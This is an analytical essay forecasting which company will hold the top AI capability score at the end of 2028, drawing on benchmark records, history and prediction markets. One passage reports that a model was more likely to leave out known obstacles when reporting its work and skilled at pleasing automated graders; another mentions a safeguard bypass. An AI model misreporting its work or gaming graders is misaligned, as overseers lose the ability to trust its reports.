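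The 2012 ImageNet win by Geoffrey Hinton's team is the closest parallel in AI to the Wrights' first flight. But as with the Wrights, the small budget doesn't reflect everything the team relied on. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and his students had recently helped large companies use them for speech recognition. The team was new to the contest but already a leader in its field. The most expensive input was the labelled pictures, which the organisers gave to every team. Large companies also reacted quickly. Google bought the three researchers' new company for $44 million within months, then won the contest in 2014. Microsoft won in 2015.

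### A rich newcomer to protein structure

Every two years, biologists hold a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. On past results, the favourites in 2018 were university groups such as Yang Zhang's in Michigan and David Baker's in Seattle. DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, entered for the first time. Its program AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest targets, and the next group did so for three.

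AlphaFold built on an idea that academics had developed. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts are close together. Other groups had already trained neural networks to find these contacts. DeepMind's network estimated the distances between parts instead, and AlphaFold then searched for a shape that fitted them.

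Few biologists would have ranked DeepMind near the top beforehand, so it was an outsider in expert standing. But it had by far the most money of any competitor. It lost about £470 million in 2018, although AlphaFold can only have accounted for a small part of that. The result is more like Raytheon's microwave oven than the Wrights' aeroplane. Two years later DeepMind entered as the favourite and won by an even wider margin.

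### ChatGPT against Google

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google looked stronger on almost every measure. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses, and it already had its own chatbot, LaMDA. Eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Chawla and colleagues discussed a Google engineer's claim that LaMDA was sentient. But Google had let only a limited number of people try LaMDA.

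OpenAI clearly won if winning means being first to give a chatbot a mass audience. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch. In December 2022, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. This is the advantage Silberzahn sees in having no reputation to protect. OpenAI's success in attracting users doesn't show that its technology was better at that point.

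Google's parent company spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022, while OpenAI's costs were reportedly about $540 million. The ratio of about 73 to 1 is close to the usual figure for Langley and the Wrights, and it is misleading in a similar way. Most of Google's money went on other things, and OpenAI had support from Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors. Most of the public had barely heard of OpenAI, but people in the field already knew it as a strong rival.

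### Anthropic's founders and their backers

Former OpenAI researchers and executives founded Anthropic in 2021 (Storyboard18, *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.5 as pace of AI development accelerates*, 2025). They included Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper. The company raised $124 million in its first year and $580 million in 2022. In February 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 as the most capable model on the index used below. By then Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion.

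Whether this was an outsider's win depends on when it is judged. The company did not exist in 2020, so it would then have come under "none of these". By early 2024 it was an obvious rival to OpenAI, the favourite, whose earlier models its founders had helped to build. The history of the flying machine has no real parallel, but a similar case would have been Charles Manly leaving Langley in 1901 with part of the workshop and finding richer backers.

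### DeepSeek's six million dollars

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said America led China in AI by two or three years. That September OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its own reasoning model, R1, and reported results similar to o1's on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

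Much of the shock came from reports that the model had cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure for V3, the model on which it built R1. It multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives about $5.6 million, and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The rental figure also understates the money needed to get started. The run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at a guessed price of $30,000 each. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had collected some 10,000 advanced chips before the United States restricted their export.

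R1 surprised anyone who believed in a lead of two or three years, but DeepSeek did not take first place. Even the improved R1 of May 2025 scores slightly below o1 on the index, and by then OpenAI had a better model than o1.

### Counting the records

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than fifty standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by using results from models tested on several of them, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

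GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. Seventeen models then held it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but it passed between companies fewer times than that because OpenAI often beat its own record. The table groups the record-holding models by company.

| Company | Took the record | Record models |
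|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro and its successors, up to GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
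| OpenAI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The table has nine changes of company. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 up to Fable 5.2. The three extra changes may have come in the spring of 2024, when OpenAI and Google both released strong models between Anthropic's two. If OpenAI and Google each held the record for a few weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet took it, the lead would have changed three more times.

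Some of the changes in the lead are too small to mean much. When Fable 5 came out, the news site ProPakistani reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. But Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and tests, and GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0 in the table behind the analysis that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that July. Epoch's range of uncertainty for each model spans more than ten points. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models with scores 0.3 points apart. The table ignores that tie, but counting it as two changes would be equally defensible.

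The time each company spent in the lead is less sensitive to such details. From GPT-4's release until Fable 5's on 9 June 2026, OpenAI held the record on at least 942 of 1,183 days, or 80%. Anthropic held it on at least 84 days and Google on at least 45. OpenAI also led on 1 January of 2024, 2025 and 2026. A prediction in January 2024 or January 2025 that the same company would lead a year later would therefore have been right, although the record changed hands at least twice in 2024 and four times in 2025.

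The same prediction for 2026 may well fail. Globaia gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, the highest so far. OpenAI has since released a new version of Astra, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* it claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. However, OpenAI chose the comparisons, and leading on one test does not establish a lead on the index.

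### Whether the biggest spender wins

Every company in the record table is American and either very rich or funded by very rich companies. So far, having the most computing power has been a poor guide to which of them leads.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, but no xAI model has held the record. The company came fairly close in July 2025 with Grok 4, which scored 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3 from April. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points more. Epoch estimates that about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations went into Grok 4, nearly eight times the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that went into GPT-5. It calls both estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more computing. By April 2026 xAI had fallen further behind, and its Grok 4.3 Beta was nine points below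 the record.

A ranking of single data centres is a rough measure of resources. Google spreads its computing over many sites and probably has more in total than xAI. Colossus 2 was still growing in 2026, so it can't have helped with models from 2025, but it may yet produce a leading model.

Meta is the other big spender that has never set a record. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133, more than 11 points behind Google's record at the time. That summer Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. Its capital spending for the year was about $72 billion. A year after Maverick, Meta's new model, Muse Spark, scored 154.6, only 3.3 points behind the record. Money probably had a good deal to do with closing most of the gap, although much of Meta's spending also served its advertising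 and social networks.

Since 2022, billions of dollars have apparently been necessary to lead but not sufficient. Among the companies that have billions, the ranking by spending has not closely matched the ranking by results. With five or six companies to compare, a moderate advantage from spending more would be hard to detect.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate also gives a rough idea of how far China trails the United States.

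A simple check is to find the earliest record-setting model that beat a follower's score. The lags below use scores from Epoch's summer 2026 table.

| Follower | Released | Score | Record model that had passed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, China, open) | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
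| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba, China, closed) | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China, open) | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | At least 8 months |

By this method the Chinese models trailed by five to seven months, somewhat longer than Epoch's average. The lag also appears longer when estimated from the 8-point gap, since the record would take nearly seven months to rise that far at 14 points a year. At the faster pace of early 2026, it would take about five months. Epoch AI adds that the developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the real gap is larger than the gap in scores.

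The same method puts the improved R1 of May 2025 about five months behind o1. Chinese companies therefore seem to have kept pace for a year without catching up. One of them, Moonshot, scored higher in April 2026 than the owner of the world's largest AI data centre.

Following also takes much less computing than leading. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, nearly the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier. It used about a seventh of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Part of the saving comes from better methods that are available to everyone, and part from knowing what to aim for. AI's followers have trailed the leaders by much less time than Santos-Dumont trailed the Wrights.

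### A prediction from October 2022

Chawla and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that a new "Ramanujan", an unknown from a distant place with entirely original ideas about AI, was unlikely to appear. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who astonished mathematicians at Cambridge before the First World War. Chawla and colleagues thought the stakes in AI were too high and large private companies controlled the necessary talent, data and computing power.

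Taken literally, the prediction has held up well. No lone genius has taken the lead since then. DeepSeek surprised people, but it had a hedge fund's money and thousands of chips, and it is based in Hangzhou, where Alibaba also has its headquarters.

The prediction was much worse at identifying which companies would lead. Chawla and colleagues cite a study that counted companies' AI staff in the United States. The top five companies had a median of about 18,000, and the next nineteen had a median of about 2,400. OpenAI had 375 employees of all kinds in January 2023, and Anthropic had fewer, so neither would have ranked near the top. Yet these two companies held the record for over nine-tenths of the period from March 2023 to June 2026. A forecaster in 2022 would have been right to rule out a lone inventor, but not a company with a few hundred people that could raise billions from the giants.

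### What the record leaves out

Companies do not always let outsiders test their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners who used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Epoch's table lists an early version without a score. OpenAI officially held the record that spring, but Anthropic may already have had the more capable model. Anthropic later restricted access to Mythos 5 as well, while releasing Fable 5 to the public, and did the same with version 5.2 of each in November. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use Mythos.

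Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Other companies may also have better models than the ones they sell. The record table gives release dates, which may be months after a company first had a model that good. A company that delays releases for safety tests will therefore look further behind than it is.

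Even a released model may not stay available. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because somebody had found a way round its safeguards. For a while, the public couldn't use the model that had just taken the record.

Which model leads also depends on the measure. On a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra only tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in September, though at about 40% of the cost per task. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low overall despite being very good in its own field. Companies' own tests need even more care. Mediasat reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on one internal test, but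 that, according to a footnote, the two were roughly level on Anthropic's other evaluations.

Holding the record is also only loosely connected to winning customers. When Google's Gemini 3 took it in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused side projects and moved staff onto the company's main models (Storyboard18, *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*). Google had reportedly declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 and took the record back, but Altman said that Gemini had affected OpenAI's business figures less than he had feared. Customers don't necessarily need the most capable model. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday work, even though Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test Anthropic ran.

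## How to estimate who will lead in artificial intelligence

"Which company will hold the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2028?" is a question definite enough to forecast. At the end of November 2026 the holder was Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster can ask about an upset in three ways:

- Will the holder be a company other than Anthropic?
- Will it be a company outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google?
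- Will it be an entrant, meaning a company with no frontier model today?

Any entrant is also outside the three leaders, so the probability has to fall from one question to the next. A forecast based on the record so far gives about 69%, 17% and 4%. Several steps are judgements, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own numbers and recalculate.

### Fixing the measure and the date

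Google held Epoch's record on 30 November 2025, and OpenAI held it a month later. But on 31 December 2025 Google was still first on LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A model's settings can also affect its rank. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 was at its maximum effort setting. With it one setting lower, the leaders were tied at 62, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

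Four rules would settle most disputes:

1. Count models that the public can use by 31 December 2028, on the scores that Epoch has published by 31 January 2029.
2. Use Epoch's central estimate to one decimal place, and give a tie to the earlier model.
3. Credit the company that trained the underlying model, even if another company has bought it since.
4. Treat a company as having a frontier model today if its best public model trailed the record by less than a year on Epoch's mid-2026 scores.

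The rule about public use excludes restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The rule about credit is needed because a small company can adapt another company's model and outrank it. The Taiwanese news report *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) gives an example from the coding table of LiveBench, another set of tests. In August 2026, Abacus.AI ranked fifth with an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, while Kimi K3 itself ranked ninth.

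On the mid-2026 scores, the followers are Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which all had frontier models but had never held the record. Everyone else is an entrant, including companies not yet founded.

### Three counts from the index

OpenAI held Epoch's record at 32 of the 45 month-ends from March 2023 to November 2026, Anthropic at 8 and Google at 2. The holder at the other three, in the spring of 2024, is uncertain. The forecast is for 25 months ahead, and the 45 month-ends include 20 pairs that far apart.

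| What happened over 25 months | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A different company led at the end | 4 of the 17 pairs with a clear leader at both dates | 24% |
| The leader at the end had never held the record at the start | 1 of 20 pairs | 5% |
| The leader at the end had no public model at the start | 4 to 7 of all 45 month-ends | 9–16% |

The 24% is less reassuring for Anthropic than it looks, because OpenAI led at the start of 13 of those 17 pairs. Anthropic led at the start of the other four, and it led again 25 months later in only two of them.

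The record has also passed from one company to another nine times in the 33 months since February 2024. At that pace it will change hands about seven more times before the end of 2028, so being ahead now is only a small advantage. The share of time each company has led is a better starting point. Anthropic led at 4 of the last 12 month-ends, which puts the chance of a different leader at 67%. The figure is 81% over all month-ends with a clear leader.

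Even the 67% depends on how we count the near-tie between Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the summer of 2026. If we counted OpenAI as the leader at that summer's three month-ends, Anthropic would have led at only one of the last 12.

For companies that have never held the record, the 5% comes from a single month-end, in November 2025, when Google was briefly ahead. Another way to count is by changes of leader. Two of the nine went to a company that had not held the record before, which is 22%, but both happened by March 2025. The right figure is probably somewhere between 5% and 22%. (Counting how often a company outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has led would give zero, but only because those three are the companies that have led.)

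The rate for companies with no earlier public model comes entirely from Anthropic, which released its first model in March 2023 and took the record less than a year later. One company's success is too little evidence for a reliable rate. The post-war products counted earlier are a broader class, and entrants introduced 26% of the radical innovations among them, with a range of 13% to 46%. That rate applies only if a radically different method takes the record, so the forecast also needs the probability that this will happen.

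### Reasons to expect a few leaders

Training a leading model is so expensive that very few companies can try. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues list computing costs among the forces that concentrate control of AI in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so the game tended to end with a few winners instead of one. Teams also stole each other's models or research secrets in many of the games. However, players act within rules that the designers chose, so the results are better evidence of what people find plausible than of what is likely.

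The cost of computing does more to keep new companies out of the race than to stop those already in it from catching up with the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, slightly more than xAI's Grok 4 had scored six months earlier. Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing to train, according to Epoch's estimates, which are partly speculative.

A second argument for concentration is that the leader's AI will speed up the leader's own research. OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. (The level above is "Critical".)

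In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the model, but a lab needs about 15 months to get halfway because research accelerates as the models improve. A lab three months behind on the same path would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. It would still be three months behind, but the gap in capability would have grown enormously.

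Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. The model also assumes diminishing returns, so four times as much computing only doubles the pace of research.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Thezvi adds that it is very good at producing whatever an automated grader will reward. Researchers will gain less from such an assistant if they have to check all its output. Competitors can also pay to use a released model for their own research, so the leader gains a lasting advantage only if it keeps its best model to itself or uses it better than they do.

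These arguments justify a low estimate of entrants' chances, but they give less reason to expect any one of the three leaders to pull away from the other two. Leads among those three have been short. Epoch AI finds that the longest lead since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### Whether a new method would let entrants in

Investors in Flapping Airplanes are betting that the large labs are working on the wrong problem. One of them, GV, complains that these labs train models on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime and still get less flexible intelligence. The start-up, founded by the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, is recruiting mathematics olympians and school-age prodigies who do not yet believe that progress depends entirely on scale.

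GV also emphasizes that some investors in the established labs have invested in Flapping Airplanes. But a fund with shares in both can profit if either succeeds, so its investment suggests only that it thinks the start-up has some chance of enormous success, which could be 2%.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, which gives him a stake in the answer, but he held this view long before he started the company.

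Readers of Astral Codex Ten discuss a more specific argument, which they credit to the researcher Steven Byrnes. Today's models stop learning once their makers release them. A system that kept learning from experience might need different training from the start. If so, the labs' existing models would be a poor foundation for it, much as upright kilns were for makers of rotary kilns.

The usual reply is that the large labs would beat outsiders anyway. Several readers say the labs are content to scale up while that works, but would all assign their researchers to find a replacement if it stopped working. One reader adds that a lab that trains a new model every couple of months has little need for one that keeps learning.

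Recent history mostly supports the reply. The largest change of method since 2023 was the reasoning model, and no new entrant gained the lead from it. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. DeepSeek had a competitive reasoning model within about four months of OpenAI's first, and Google took the record with one after six months.

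The reply can still fail, because a lab may have a new method and be slow to use it, as Google was with its chatbot before ChatGPT. An entrant could also keep its method secret for a while, but it would need a great deal of computing to turn the method into a record-breaking model, and raising the money for that without telling anyone why would be difficult.

A reasonable estimate is a 10% chance that the record model at the end of 2028 will depend on a method so different that today's models were little help in building it. Someone convinced by LeCun might say 30%, which would raise the entrants' chance from about 4% to 9%.

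### Pauses, withdrawals and governments

In 2026 leading companies lost time for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July, and 商傳媒 reports that the safety filters added for the relaunch also blocked some harmless coding requests. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, while AI executives were jointly calling for slower research.

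Epoch's record rises by about 1.2 points a month, so even a complete stop of 19 days would set a company back by less than one point. A gap that small could still decide who leads on a particular date, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were only 0.3 points apart. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so abandoning the version in between doesn't seem to have slowed it much.

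Longer slowdowns may delay a lab less than they appear to. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing it uses for research takes 22 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing. That four-month delay would still be enough for a close rival to take the lead. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

A pause by one leader therefore mainly helps the other two. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A pause would probably put a Chinese company in the lead only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped for several months while it carried on. No agreement requires them to stop. All three signed the White House accord of September 2026, along with Meta and xAI, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed.

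The timing of a pause also matters, because a company that paused in early 2027 would have well over a year to recover, while a pause in November 2028 might decide who leads.

Governments could do more lasting damage. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that on the harshest reading, Amazon and Microsoft would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic, which then could not have remained a frontier lab. On Anthropic's reading, which most lawyers seemed to share, the label affected only work on military contracts. Traders' estimate of Anthropic's value at its public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within days. The traders were probably right that the danger was small, but even a small danger of this kind is a reason not to be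 very confident in any single company.

### Dividing up the probability

The entrants' chance combines two possibilities. An entrant could win with a new method, or it could win with the methods that everyone uses now:

entrants' chance = m × e + (1 − m) × s

The entrants' overall chance is m × e + (1 − m) × s, where m is the chance that a new method takes the record, e is the entrants' chance if it does, and s is their chance if it does not. With m at 10%, e at 26% and s at 1%, their overall chance is 2.6% + 0.9%, or 3.5%.

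Using the post-war rate of 26% for e is debatable. The rate measures who first sold a product, and by December 2028 a larger company might have copied an entrant that came first in 2027, so 26% could be too high. But software needs no factories, and American investors have been generous to AI start-ups, so it could also be too low. The central estimate therefore leaves the rate unchanged.

For the followers, the central estimate is about halfway between the 5% and the 22% counted from the index, and the variants use those two figures themselves. (The 22% includes Anthropic's first record, which also resembles an entrant's win, so the high variant counts some of the same evidence twice.)

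| Step | Basis | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method takes the record (m) | Judgement | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Entrants' chance if it does (e) | Post-war products, with the ends of the range | 13% | 26% | 46% |
| Entrants' chance otherwise (s) | Judgement | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Some entrant leads | Calculated | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Some follower leads | Index counts; central figure a judgement | 5% | 13% | 22% |
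| Some company outside the three leads | Sum of the two rows above | 6% | 17% | 31% |

That leaves 83% in the central estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined. Dividing it by their shares of the last 12 month-ends would give OpenAI 55%, Anthropic 28% and Google 0%. An equal split would give each about 28%. One year is a short record, so averaging the two splits seems sensible, which gives OpenAI 41%, Anthropic 28% and Google 14%.

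The last adjustment, which is a judgement, takes eight points from OpenAI. Five go to Google, which has the most money of the three and led the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 came out. The other three go to Anthropic because it leads now.

| Holder on 31 December 2028 | Low (few upsets) | Central | High (many upsets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 42% | 31% | 22% |
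| Google | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Meta | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| xAI | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| The four Chinese followers together | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Any other company | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| **A company other than Anthropic** | **58%** | **69%** | **78%** |
| **A company outside the three leaders** | **6%** | **17%** | **31%** |
| **A company with no frontier model today** | **1%** | **4%** | **9%** |

The splits between named companies are judgements in all three columns. The low and high variants show the results when every choice leans the same way. They are not confidence intervals, and the truth could lie outside them.

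Most conditions on the earlier checklist suggest that entrants have a low chance of leading. An attempt is extremely expensive, the next step mostly uses skills the leaders already have, and their existing customers want the better model. But researchers change employers, followers release models that anyone can study, and there are several possible routes to a better model. This is why followers get three times the probability that entrants do.

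### What traders and experts expected

People bet on AI leadership at exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens. A price of 66 cents therefore suggests a chance of about 66%. There seems to be no market for Epoch's index at the end of 2028, and the available prices are for other measures and much shorter periods.

On 14 August 2026, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic a 66% chance of having the best model on LMArena's ranking at the end of the year, OpenAI 14.5% and xAI 9.4%, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). If the prices add up to 100%, companies outside the three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had between 9% and 19%, depending on how much of the rest belonged to Google. The central estimate of 17% for 2028 lies within that range, but it may be slightly low because a forecast that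 allows more time for upsets should normally be higher.

Experts gave Anthropic a lower chance than traders did. In the same month, Kalshi's contract on Anthropic topping LiveBench's coding table at the end of the year traded close to 60 cents. Asked about the same contract, a panel of eight experts put Anthropic at 35.0% and OpenAI at 36.7%, 商傳媒 reports. The panel also gave 9.5% to companies that Kalshi had not listed. If one of those companies wins, a trader who bought all nine contracts gets nothing.

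A forecast's accuracy can be checked only after the result is known. Manifold users, who bet play money, forecast which company would be first on LMArena at the end of 2025. Google almost certainly won, because PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists it at 99.9% in a copy of the matching Polymarket contracts. The Brier score in the table is the sum of the squared differences between each company's probability and its result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

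| When | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early on, with 59 traders | 21% | 39% | 18% | 9% | 0.82 |
| May 2025, with 115 traders | 47% | 24% | 7% | 10% | 0.36 |
| December 2025, with 166 traders | 82% | 12% | 1% | 3% | 0.05 |

The early prices come from one copy of *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* and the others from copies made in May and December. A forecaster who gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a one-third chance each would have scored 0.67, better than the early traders. Betting that the leader would stay ahead would also have failed. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) records that OpenAI was first on the same ranking on 5 December 2024.

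Prediction-market traders can be badly overconfident even over a few months. At the start of 2026, prices in *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) gave Google a 79% chance and Anthropic less than 4%. Google then lost the equivalent market for the end of February, according to Accrue, which lists prediction markets. By 13 June, the top model on LMArena was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, according to Struct, a similar site.

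Prices also react to gossip. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's posts praising Grok sent its price up more than fivefold within hours, before it fell nearly all the way back. Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed that people were misreading a ranking, bought Google's contracts at about 40 cents and sold them at 87.

The method used for 2028 can be tested once over the full 25 months. At the end of October 2024, OpenAI had led at 5 of the previous 12 month-ends and Anthropic at 4, with 3 uncertain. Without the last adjustment, the same steps would have given OpenAI a 37% chance of leading 25 months later, Anthropic 32% and Google 14%. Anthropic led at the end of November 2026. A forecaster who relied on the 76% of pairs in which the leader stayed the same would have given Anthropic at most 24%. The test is weak because its rates come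 partly from the same period, and because nobody knew in 2024 which three companies to group together.

### What would change the estimate

The changes in the table are judgements, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad news about a favoured company.

| Event | Change to the central estimate |
|---|---|
| Epoch scores a new model from Meta or xAI within two points of the record | Double that company's chance |
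| An entrant matches the record with a tenth of the computing | Raise the entrants from 4% to between 10% and 15% |
| One company holds the record for a whole year | Raise that company to at least 50% |
| The three leaders accept a binding speed limit and the followers do not | Raise companies outside the three from 17% to about 30% |
| A government cuts a leader off from its suppliers of computing | Lower that company to about 5%, and give most of the difference to the other two leaders |
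| The leaders stop releasing their best models | Choose another measure, because the index would no longer show who is ahead |

Even if none of this happens, the forecast should change as the date approaches. A two-point lead is weak evidence of who will finish first when 25 months remain, but it could be strong evidence when one month remains. By then, the forecaster should mainly ask who is about to release a new model.

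### Three errors in numbers

The Wright brothers' success alone should not raise the estimated chance of a leader from outside the three from 17% to anything near 50%. Adding the flying machine to the earlier tally of prizes and state contests would change the number of outsider wins from none in five to one in six, or 17%. Even that change would be too large, because the flying machine would be included only for being a famous upset.

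Another error is to choose the reference class that gives the preferred answer. Someone who hopes an entrant will win could use the 73% rate from before the Second World War instead of the 26% rate from after it, which would raise the entrants' chance from 3.5% to 8.2%. Someone who expects the giants to win could point to the contests that no outsider won and set the rate at zero, which would lower the entrants' chance to 0.9%. Both could describe their forecast as based on history. It is safer to choose the class first and publish the result alongside the alternatives.

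The most common error may be to give one outsider the chance that all of them share. If 40 start-ups share the entrants' 4%, each has an average chance of 0.1%. Flapping Airplanes has more money and attention than most and might deserve ten times the average, but that is still only 1%. A forecaster who considers the start-ups one at a time and gives each 2% can assign them 80% in total without noticing.

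Thinly traded markets contain the same mistake. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* gave each of twelve companies outside the three leaders a 7% to 21% chance of reaching first place on LMArena that year. More than one company can reach first place in a year, so the prices need not add up to 100%. But if the chances were independent, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one of the twelve would succeed, which is hard to believe. People had traded only about $14,000 in the whole market, and nobody had traded Alibaba's contract, which was listed at 9%.
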